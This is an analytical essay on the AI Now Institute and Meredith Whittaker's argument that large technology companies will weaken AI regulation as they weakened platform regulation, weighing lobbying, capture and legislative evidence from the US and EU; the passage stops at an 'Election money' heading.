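# AI Now, Meredith Whittaker and the argument that industry will weaken AI rules as it weakened platform rules

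## Who are these critics, and what exactly do they claim?

The AI Now Institute is a policy research organisation in New York that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and the power of the companies behind it. Its staff and a loose circle of like-minded critics argue that a few large technology companies weakened the public response to the harms of online platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, and will use the same power to weaken AI regulation. They also distrust much of what is called "AI safety" regulation (rules against severe or catastrophic risks from the most capable models), especially when AI companies propose it. The best known of these critics is Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal.

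### The institute and its people

Whittaker, then at Google, and Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, founded AI Now at New York University in 2017. The year before, they had led a White House symposium on what AI would do to work, health care and inequality. The AI Now Institute has operated independently since mid-2022 and, by its own account, takes no money from corporate donors; foundations pay for its work. Amba Kak, a lawyer, and Sarah Myers West now lead it. Kak made its case at a U.S. House hearing in May 2025, and Myers West did so before a Senate committee a year later.

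All three women have also worked for a regulator. In 2021 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law, brought in Whittaker, Kak and Myers West as AI advisers. OpenAI released ChatGPT during Kak and Myers West's last month there, and they wrote their best-known report within six months of leaving.

Whittaker joined Google in 2006. In 2018 she wrote a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for Google to develop machine vision for drones. More than three thousand employees signed it, and Google let the contract lapse. That autumn she helped organise a walkout of about 20,000 staff over the company's handling of sexual misconduct. She later said that Google had retaliated, and she left in July 2019. She has been president of the Signal Foundation since September 2022. Signal refuses to adopt what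 she calls the "surveillance business model", which means earning money by collecting data about people, mainly to target advertising.

Whittaker remains AI Now's chief adviser, and Kak sits on the Signal Foundation's board, according to GBH's *Amba Kak*. Whittaker's essays and AI Now's reports are therefore close to being a single source, so agreement between them is weak corroboration.

### Capture and lobbying

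The critics fear a version of regulatory capture, the process by which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) traces the idea to the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that industries generally acquire their own regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The usual explanation is that a rule may be worth billions to a handful of companies but only a few dollars to each member of the public, so only the companies organise to influence it.

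Lobbying is an attempt to influence a decision, and it can fail. Everyone with an interest in policy does it, including AI Now. Capture is a result, and it can happen with little lobbying, for instance when an agency lacks expertise and has to rely on the industry for guidance. A successful lobbying campaign is not always capture either, because a company that kills a bill leaves no rule to serve anyone. AI Now's writers complain about both capture and blocked bills, so only some of their examples are capture in the strict sense.

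Fear of capture can also lead to calls for less regulation. Dickinson and AI Now both expect companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson concludes that legislatures should write fewer new rules and leave AI to the general law of fraud, contract and injury, while AI Now wants rules that leave companies less to bargain over.

### The thesis of 2023 and its restatement

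In *Confronting Tech Power*, to which Whittaker contributed, Kak and Myers West (2023) sum up the central claim as "There is no AI without Big Tech." By Big Tech they mean Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft, and they base the claim on three advantages these companies have.

The first is data. Companies that watch people's behaviour most widely and deeply will, they argue, have an edge in building consumer AI products, and they buy other companies to widen it. The second is computing power. Training and running large models takes chips, data centres and scarce engineers, and only a handful of companies own the infrastructure. AI startups rent it, which makes them "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" that usually compete to be bought by one of the giants. A company that controls a scarce input can also use it against rivals. Kak and Myers West cite Microsoft, which threatened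 to cut off customers' access to its Bing search data if they used it to build rival AI tools.

Unlike the other advantages, the geopolitical one does nothing to improve a product. Kak and Myers West argue that officials have come to see AI companies as national assets in a contest with China, so policy boosts the companies and never restrains them. This advantage matters most to an argument about regulation because it explains why a government might not want to regulate even where it could.

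Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) restated the thesis two years later in *Artificial Power*. They observed that the field had looked open in early 2023, with challengers such as Stability AI and Inflection, but that by June 2025 the main companies were Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI (backed by Microsoft) and Anthropic (backed by Amazon and Google). They also put somewhat less emphasis on behavioural data and more on control over the routes to customers: Microsoft's office software, Google's search engine, Meta's advertising system and Apple's phones. When the US government asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. They took this as a sign that even the most famous startup needed a large company's distribution.

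Two further claims were new. The first was that the cloud companies benefit whether or not AI booms, because they can rent out computing power during a boom and turn much of it to other uses otherwise. The second was that AI was a bubble with no profitable uses "on the horizon". This second claim has held up poorly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, calls the company profitable and reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026. The claim about concentration does not depend on AI being a bubble, and may be stronger if it is not one.

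### The argument in steps

No single text sets out the whole argument from platforms to AI, so the version below is reconstructed from AI Now's two reports, Kak's testimony and interviews, and shorter articles by the same writers.

1. The large platforms grew on a business model that pays companies to watch people and hold their attention, and this did serious harm. Kak called it "a very corrosive business model" at the House hearing. Whittaker traces it to decisions of the 1990s.
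2. When the public demanded strong rules, the companies used their money and political connections to stop the rules or soften them. Kak and Myers West's stock example is a Washington state law on facial recognition, which passed with Microsoft's support and prescribed audits where campaigners had wanted a ban on police use.
3. Delay helped the companies, because a business model is much harder to change once a whole economy has grown up around it.
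4. AI depends on the same companies, through data, computing power and geopolitical standing.
5. Those companies still want what all corporations want, which is growth, profit and a high share price, and AI has given them more money and a better excuse.
6. So, unless the public forces a different outcome, they will weaken the rules on AI as they weakened the rules on platforms.

Without the condition in its last step, the argument would predict that industry will inevitably weaken AI rules, which its proponents reject. *Confronting Tech Power* is a call to act. Kak and Myers West insist that "there is nothing about artificial intelligence that is inevitable", and as proof they cite facial recognition, which seemed to be spreading unstoppably in 2018 until local campaigns pushed city governments into banning it. In 2025 they and Brennan also pointed to the court rulings that Google held illegal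 monopolies in search and advertising. A strict AI law that passed after a public campaign would be consistent with their argument, and it is what they are asking for.

Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also draws the platform analogy. According to Tech Policy Press' *Senate Commerce Hearing on 30 Years of Section 230*, he told senators not to repeat with AI the mistake of Section 230, the 1996 law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post.

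### Three forecasts under one name

"Industry will weaken AI rules" can mean at least three things, and the critics move between them.

Weakening AI rules can mean having none. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), published on security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, addressed a plan to use preemption, in which a higher authority's law bars laws made below it, to stop US states from regulating AI. According to the post, AI companies and their investors had argued for years that a patchwork of state laws is unworkable and that regulation would let China win the AI race, and were now spending heavily on lobbying to promote these arguments.

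It can also mean that there will be rules that the industry likes. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, feared a federal law that requires some basic disclosures from companies and then forbids the states to require more. They judged this outcome as harmful as having no regulation. Predicting weak rules is different from predicting none, and harder to check, because someone has to decide what counts as weak. A workable test is whether the law makes a company do anything it was not already doing.

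The last version of the argument is that rules will arrive too late. In AI Now Institute's *The GOP Bill That Would Unleash AI Is Getting Closer to Passing*, Kak drew the lesson from a decade of social media that it is "close to impossible to play catch up" once harmful business models have taken hold. Slow legislatures and fast adoption would be enough to cause this, even if no one acted in bad faith.

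One event can support one of these forecasts and contradict another. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion, and to change its products for under-age users, after prosecutors from 47 states accused it of designing products it knew were addictive and harmful to children. Anyone who had predicted that platforms would escape all consequences was wrong. Kak took the settlement as support for the forecast that rules would come late. Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026) quotes her saying that fines after the harm are not enough and that rules must reach "the root cause of the business model". She has a point, but the three forecasts together cover almost every possible outcome except a strict, early rule that is enforced. This makes the argument as a whole hard to disprove, so a fair test has to pick one forecast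 beforehand.

### Are they the same companies?

Step 4 is the easiest to check, and its weakest part is the claimed data advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading AI companies without a social network or search engine to collect data from. Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, said at the same House hearing that hardly anyone had heard of OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared, and that America owed its lead in AI to startups, "not to Big Tech".

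The critics were largely right about computing power. Anthropic's prospectus shows how much a leading AI developer can owe. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that the company has promised Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft just under $45 billion. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as the suppliers deliver. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. Some of Anthropic's capital also comes from its suppliers. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets, and notes from the chip company Broadcom cover Anthropic's chip rent at 9%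 interest.

But Anthropic is more independent than the barnacle comparison suggests. Kak and Myers West expected startups to end up inside one of the giants, and Anthropic is going public instead. Its founders keep control through a special class of share, Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, and by Mowshowitz's reading the company has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that it also plans to set up its own data centres. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion. If those totals include the sums owed to the three cloud companies, those sums make up somewhere between a third and a half, which is heavy dependence but leaves room for other suppliers. A cloud company that is counting on $121 billion from Anthropic also depends on Anthropic.

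OpenAI's ties to Microsoft had similarly loosened by mid-2025. Brennan and colleagues describe an early deal that required OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud, and a later one that dropped this requirement but let Microsoft keep a fifth of OpenAI's revenue and access to its technology. OpenAI turned to the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle for new data centres, in a $500 billion venture called Stargate. Brennan and colleagues call this relationship "mutual dependence", which is a fairer description than "barnacles".

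OpenAI has also become a political force in its own right. When its chief global affairs officer published a policy essay in November 2026, Brennan dismissed it as a private company "trying to advocate for policies for its own benefit", a remark listed on the AI Now Institute's *Press* page. Step 4 should therefore refer to the same companies plus a few new ones that they supply and partly own. The conclusion can survive that change, because step 5 applies to any company with money and something to lose. But the record of how Google, Meta and Microsoft dealt with platform rules is weaker evidence about companies that did not exist or had no lobbyists at the time, and whose interests may differ. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban on state AI laws that the US Chamber of Commerce was supporting.

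Chinese developers are the clearest exception to the slogan "no AI without Big Tech". In January 2025 the startup DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost, and it published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could run it. Brennan and colleagues replied that work at the frontier still needs enormous computing power, that DeepSeek was widely believed to have trained its model on the outputs of one of OpenAI's, and that cheaper AI means more use of AI, which the cloud companies will sell. The last reply is a good argument about who profits in America, but it does not make the slogan true of the whole world. Bhargava put the best Chinese models at 85 to 90 percent of the way to the American frontier in May 2025, and in late 2026 the strongest open-weight Chinese models were still only months behind. Some of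 them come from China's own tech giants, such as Alibaba, which runs its own cloud and shopping platforms.

These developers have little say over American law, but they indirectly help the companies that AI Now is worried about, because each strong Chinese model makes it easier to argue to Congress against restraining American ones.

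## How, on their account, did industry weaken the response to platform harms?

The critics' account begins well before Facebook. In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, a keynote to a computer security conference, Whittaker (2024) traced the power of today's platforms to choices the US government made when it opened the internet to business.

### The government's choice in the 1990s

Strong encryption scrambles data so that outsiders cannot read it, and at the start of the 1990s US law classed it as a munition. Companies needed permission to build it into products and distribute them widely. Online shopping could not grow without encryption, because customers needed to send their card details safely, but police and intelligence agencies wanted to keep a way of listening in.

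The Clinton administration's 1997 *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* endorsed advertising as the way to pay for online services and set no limits on the data companies could collect about people. Drawing on the scholar Matthew Crain, Whittaker argues that the framework encouraged surveillance as well as permitting it, because companies that sell targeted advertising gain by knowing more about their users. Two years later the government dropped almost all export controls on encryption. Civil liberties campaigners had fought for this alongside large technology companies, and it is remembered as a victory for privacy.

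Whittaker thinks the campaigners mistook encryption for privacy. Companies were now free to encrypt or not, and they chose whatever suited their business. They quickly adopted SSL, which protects payments. But the large email providers left PGP, which hides messages even from the provider, out of their standard service. She gives the example of a mother in Nebraska who helped her daughter get an abortion and was serving two years in prison at the time of the speech. Key evidence came from unencrypted Facebook messages that Meta had handed over.

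Lobbying plays a fairly small part in this story. The administration wanted American companies to dominate a world market that its Commerce Department expected to be worth about $1.4 trillion by 2003. Subscriptions and public funding were available alternatives, and the government's own advisers warned about the danger to privacy. Whittaker also suspects that the security agencies gave up their fight against encryption because they could get the data from the companies instead. She admits she has "no hard proof", but notes that in 2000 the National Security Agency began a programme, BULLRUN, to gain access through relationships with technology firms. The industry did not need to capture officials who already shared its aims. The episode is therefore better evidence for AI Now's geopolitical claim that governments go easy on companies they regard as national assets than for its claim about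 lobbying.

### Facial recognition in Washington state

Kak and Myers West's main example of what they call co-optation, a much more recent one, is facial recognition. As more campaigners called for bans on it, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and began to say they supported it, often in their marketing. Kak and Myers West say the fine print showed that the companies supported only mild measures, which they were using to undercut stronger ones. Washington state's law, which Microsoft backed, required audits and consultation with affected groups but did not ban police use.

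A company would prefer a weaker law that requires audits to a ban, because an audit adds a cost but leaves the market open. An audit law also lets legislators say they have dealt with the problem. Some of Microsoft's investors had doubts about its lobbying. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, an order of Catholic nuns, used shareholder proposals to seek a ban on selling facial recognition to governments and a review of whether the company's lobbying matched its stated principles.

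But the example shows only that Microsoft supported a law weaker than the one campaigners wanted. To show that Microsoft weakened the law, Kak and Myers West would need evidence that a ban could have passed without Microsoft's involvement, and they offer none. If the alternative was no law at all, Microsoft's support made regulation stronger.

### The record in Congress

The 117th Congress, which sat in 2021 and 2022, provides better evidence of industry influence. After a long House investigation, members of both parties introduced a package of antitrust bills aimed at the largest platforms. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped platforms from favouring their own products, for instance in Amazon's search results. The Open App Markets Act would have required Apple and Google to allow apps from outside their own stores. Other bills would have restricted acquisitions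 and made it easier for users to switch services.

Kak and Myers West collected figures on the campaign against these bills. Four of the companies used 38 lobbyists against the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, and 14 of those lobbyists had worked for powerful congressional leaders. Amazon sent 20 lobbyists to the Senate Judiciary Committee. More than 80 former staff of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, worked directly or indirectly for the large technology companies. Amazon and Google also funded a group that claimed to represent 5,000 small businesses, many of which had never heard of it. Kak and Myers West say that lobbying rose by almost $95 million between 2021 and 2022, but that figure is probably the amount spent, because the Bloomberg headline they cite calls it a "spending spree".

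Neither of the two main bills reached a vote in the full Senate, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. Several analyses blamed Schumer, who controlled the schedule. Two smaller measures became law despite industry opposition. One raised the fees for reviewing large mergers, and the other stopped companies from moving states' antitrust cases to a different court. Lobbying may not have decided the outcome, because the coalition behind the bills was, as Kak and Myers West put it, "tenuous". Still, industry campaigned heavily against specific bills that then failed to get a vote, which is much stronger evidence than the Washington law. Judges later ruled against Google's monopolies under old antitrust law, without needing these bills.

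Industry's part in the failure of federal privacy legislation is harder to isolate. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, blames the long gridlock on disputes over whether individuals may sue, whether a federal law should override state laws, and whether companies must get consent before collecting data or only let people opt out. Companies have a stake in all of these disputes, but so do states with their own privacy laws, which a weak federal law could override. In June 2026 the House did pass data protections for minors and a federal registry of data brokers as part of a larger children's safety bill.

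That larger bill, the KIDS Act, competes with the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA. KOSA would impose a "duty of care", a legal obligation to prevent harms to children such as eating disorders and depression. The House bill would require only that platforms have "reasonable policies" against a list of harms that includes sexual exploitation and drug sales. The House passed it by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless". *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved KOSA unanimously on 5 August. Senator Richard Blumenthal then asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can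 block, and Rand Paul objected.

KOSA was still not law in the autumn. Members of both chambers were treating the duty of care as a red line, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). In mid-November, senators still hoped to pass online safety legislation through the annual defence bill, Mollenkamp reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026).

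Industry opposed KOSA, but so did free-speech groups. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) shows that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had a meeting in the Senate majority leader's office in March 2026, which is evidence of access but not of influence. Before the vote, negotiators strengthened the House bill in some respects by letting states pass stricter laws and removing a requirement that platforms' policies take technical feasibility into account. A committee weakened a separate House bill, changing it from a ban on social media for children under 16 to a requirement that platforms get parental consent before processing those children's data. This looks like what happened in Washington state, although worries about free speech could explain the change as well as lobbying could.

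### Laws that watch users more closely

Whittaker argues that passing more laws that promise to hold platforms accountable would not solve the problem, because many of them leave the surveillance business model intact and increase monitoring. Her examples include a European proposal on child abuse material, Australia's online safety codes, and Britain's Online Safety Bill, which had become law a few months before she spoke. She says such measures require companies to check users' ages and police what users say, and that some would weaken the encryption that protects private messages. A weakness built into a network for one country's police affects its users everywhere.

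She has an interest here, since Signal's whole service depends on encryption. But the KIDS Act gives some support to her argument. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that platforms would have to find out which users are teenagers to avoid liability, and would probably do so with identity documents, face scans or analysis of users' activity. According to Roll Call, the House negotiators also deleted a clause against reading the bill as requiring weaker encryption or other security tools.

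This criticism fits awkwardly with the claim that industry weakens rules. In February 2024, for example, Nevada's attorney general asked a court to stop Meta from offering encrypted messages to minors. Whittaker condemned the request, which put her on Meta's side. If such laws are bad, much of the blame belongs to the officials and campaigners who wanted them, and industry resistance may sometimes protect the public. A law can also be strict towards companies without addressing their business model, so strictness alone is a poor measure of whether the critics have got what they want.

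### Delay and the Meta settlement

Kak emphasizes time more. Her lesson from social media is that regulators struggle to catch up with an entrenched business model. In 2025, in remarks quoted by the AI Now Institute about the attempt to block state AI laws, she said that even a five-year pause would be long enough for bills to be introduced, delayed, debated and challenged in court.

Meta's settlement of August 2026 is a good test of this. *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that the settlement came only days into a trial brought by four states. *Ten Things States Should Do with the Meta Settlement Money* (Meyer and Nguyen, 2026) puts the maximum payment at $16.7 billion, below the usual figure of $17.1 billion, and says the states will receive at least $1.2 billion a year for ten years.

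Meta also agreed to change its products. *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) lists a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18 that only a parent can change, no access between midnight and six in the morning, no notifications during school hours, and the option of a non-personalised feed. *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (Bond, 2026) describes the year as "a wave of setbacks" for social media companies.

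Democracy Now! quotes Kak calling the terms "the least they can do", and she still wanted rules for the business model itself. Kliger (2026), a reporter, interviewed a former Meta employee and several legal experts, and almost all of them said the terms left out the algorithm that selects posts to keep people engaged. Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026) reports that supporters of legislation in Congress said the country still needed a law.

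Kak is right that the advertising business survives, and the settlement binds only one company, but its terms are stronger than she suggests. Meta sells advertisers its users' time and attention, so a two-hour limit does affect the business model, at least for teenagers. The settlement also came through state prosecutors and the courts, where the lobbying that helped stop bills in the Senate has less influence. The evidence supports her on timing, since Facebook had reached a billion users by 2012 and these limits came 14 years later.

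### Explanations that do not need lobbying

American law would have made platforms hard to regulate even without industry lobbying. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) names three obstacles: Section 230's protection from liability for users' posts, the constitutional protection of speech, and trade secret law. Section 230 also protects platforms when they remove posts in good faith, so legislatures can't easily punish them for leaving posts up or taking them down. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) cites Florida and Texas laws that tried to stop platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint and were promptly challenged under the First Amendment. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) explains that California's design rules for children's services face similar objections.

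Legal limits do not fully explain the weak response to platform harms. Bills on app stores and merger fees raise few free speech questions, yet they were among those that companies fought hardest. Industry is also partly behind the constitutional obstacles, since the challenge to California's rules comes from NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies. Whittaker similarly complains that companies have used the First Amendment and Section 230 as shields.

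The two parties also want different things from platform rules. *Generative AI regulation can learn from social media regulation* (2024) traces accusations that platforms are biased against conservatives back almost a decade. Legislators who think platforms remove too much content cannot easily write a law with those who think they remove too little. This disagreement explains the lack of content rules well, but it doesn't explain why the antitrust bills failed, since antitrust, like children's safety, had support from both parties.

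Some people doubt the harms or think that restraint was right. ITIF refers to "real or perceived harms" and argues that nobody could have written good rules for social media 20 years ago, when people still disagree about what those rules should be. Regulation also has drawbacks. A law against online sex trafficking can put sex workers in danger, and a ban on targeted advertising might mean that users have to pay. The Meta case did not resolve the argument about harm, because the company settled before the trial ended.

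ITIF's point about hindsight is strong on teenagers and recommendation algorithms, which few people were thinking about in 1997. It is much weaker on privacy, because Whittaker's history shows that experts and government advisers warned about commercial surveillance at the time, and ITIF itself says Congress should have passed a national privacy law "years ago".

### Europe's different result

The European Union did pass laws that reach the surveillance business model, so Whittaker's criticism of accountability laws does not apply to all of them. Its General Data Protection Regulation governs the use of personal data. Its Digital Markets Act of 2022 limits how the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, may combine data from different services, and requires them to offer an equivalent, less personalised service to people who refuse to hand over their data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal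 court relied on data protection law when it ruled against automated firing in a case that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Kak and Myers West welcomed the Digital Markets Act but doubted it would be enough. They did not know how firmly officials would enforce it, and they thought its size threshold might exclude companies such as Twitter. They also judged that data protection law had failed to prevent some of the worst uses of biometric technology.

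Large technology companies lobbied in Brussels too. Members of the European Parliament filed eight complaints accusing them of illegal covert lobbying before the vote on the Digital Markets Act, which passed anyway. Regulation was easier in Europe because it has no First Amendment or Section 230. Europe also had something to gain from it, as Kak and Myers West acknowledge, because American and Asian companies had largely eclipsed its own. The comparison cannot separate these two causes, but it suggests that lobbying works best on a government that already wants the companies to succeed.

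## Has industry weakened AI regulation in the ways they predicted?

Legislators who want to regulate AI need someone to explain how it works and what it does to people. Whittaker (2021) warned in *The Steep Cost of Capture* that the companies legislators might regulate were gaining control of that knowledge.

### Research and expertise

Whittaker argued that the AI advances of the 2010s came less from scientific breakthroughs than from data and computing power held by a few companies. Academics who wanted to study modern AI therefore depended on those companies, which gave the companies influence over what they studied. She compared this to the Cold War, when the US military shaped university research and punished dissenters.

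*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is based on 17 interviews about industry's influence on AI policy, held in early 2024. The interviewees worked on AI policy, and most were Americans in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. In ten of the interviews, academia came up as an important channel for industry influence. One researcher recalled asking a small group at an AI fairness conference, all of them very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had. So company ties are hard to avoid in this field, but they do not reliably make researchers agree with the companies. A former congressional staffer described a subtler effect, in which companies support academics who already agree with them and don't have to change anyone's mind.

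In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as comments from businesses, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. They found little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through the information they supply in public comments alone.

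That is a narrow test of Whittaker's argument. Tran and colleagues recorded who cited research but not who had paid for it, and they could not measure whether any comment changed a rule. Companies can also make their case in other ways, and an executive who can get a private meeting has less need to cite research in a public comment. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did.

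### What the policy experts feared

Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Their counts for nine of these are below.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose the race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and trade associations |
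| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Promising money to candidates who oppose regulation |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Slowing the work of standards bodies |
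| Information overload | 1 | Sending an agency more comments than it can assess |

Like AI Now, most interviewees worried that industry would bring about weak regulation or none, and only three interviews touched on companies using rules to hold back competitors. But most interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI (the EU's term for models that can be put to many uses) had been captured. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it leads to an outcome against the public interest, and their interviewees named 14 goals that regulation might serve. People who disagree about those goals will also disagree about which outcomes are against the public interest.

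The counts measure how many experts consider a channel important, not how much companies achieve through it. The sample was small and not random, and it left out anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviews took place before the United States, Britain or the EU had begun to enforce rules on such models.

### Europe: exemption, then delay

In September 2022 industry groups issued a joint statement against making the developers of general-purpose AI liable under the EU's planned AI Act. They wanted the duties to fall on whoever put a model to a risky use, such as a bank assessing loan applicants. That would have spared the developer, who knows most about how the model was built. OpenAI also sent European regulators a white paper urging them to read the rules for high-risk uses narrowly. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) gives this as an example of capture.

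Industry lobbied heavily. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that 77 percent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Two others mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official with a record of criticising technology companies. He co-founded the French AI startup Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it.

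Industry lost on the main point, because developers of general-purpose models did not get the general exemption they had asked for. The Act, which became law in 2024, requires these developers to document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Lobbying may have narrowed these duties, since one interviewee described attempts to widen an exemption for open-source models, and the final law frees such models from some of the paperwork.

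Companies had more success in delaying the rules. In July 2026 an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Rules for uses such as hiring and credit, due in August 2026, will now apply from December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

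Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, offer evidence of the pressure behind such decisions. They searched 100 news articles about the final negotiations over the AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 instances that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. The most common patterns included the argument that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was openly calling for deregulation by October 2025.

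An official who repeats an industry argument may have heard it from industry, or may just agree with it. The delay also had other causes. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies needed to comply. Executives from European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, so the demand did not come only from American technology giants. The delay fits Kak's forecast that rules will arrive too late, but it is weaker evidence that Big Tech was responsible. The same amendment also tightened the original Act by banning AI apps that make fake nude images of people.

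### Congress and the states

A federal law that overrides state laws appeals to companies because they could win once in Congress instead of fighting in fifty states. In May 2025 the House voted to block enforcement of state AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, even though large parts of the industry supported it.

In November 2025, Republican lawmakers again tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026, and in July the FTC sought comment on a policy statement that would treat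 federal rules as partly overriding laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. Meanwhile, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported in June that more states were regulating AI.

Pressure can still weaken state rules without a federal law. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination when they use AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and so did the Justice Department. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a milder one that mainly requires companies to notify people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed "many important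 safety and testing requirements". But the governor, Jared Polis, had expressed reservations when he signed the original, so the lawsuits may only have hastened a change he already wanted.

The most serious bill in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their first version, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. They later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. The act resembles the federal law that Brennan, Kak and Myers West feared in 2025, which would set basic disclosure duties and forbid states to go further.

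AI Now also uses the word "preempts" about the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up permits for energy and transport projects such as power lines and pipelines but does not ban state AI laws. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026), published on 13 November, calls the Act a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry and its protections for electricity customers "token". It also says the Act overrides the few means local, state and tribal authorities have of holding Big Tech accountable.

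Environmental groups had similar complaints. Chow (2026), in *Congress’s Permitting Bill Is a ‘Massive Giveaway’ to the AI Data Center*, reports that they feared the bill would help build gas-powered data centres. Supporters said it would make data centres pay their way. According to Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who co-wrote the bill, estimated that data centres could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the bill helps data centres but is not an unqualified gift to them.

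The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33, with 15 Democrats in favour, including Chuck Schumer. The House passed it on 1 December by 249 to 176, according to Boudreaux (2026), in *Federal bill boosting energy grid, data center buildout heads to Trump's desk*. By then 71 percent of Americans polled by Heatmap News said they would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. Congress therefore passed a bill that helps an unpopular industry less than a month after an election in which data centres were a major issue, which fits AI Now's claim that officials treat AI as a national asset. The vote is weaker evidence of AI lobbying, because renewable energy and fossil fuel companies also stood to gain, and Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, names both alongside data centres.

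### Election money

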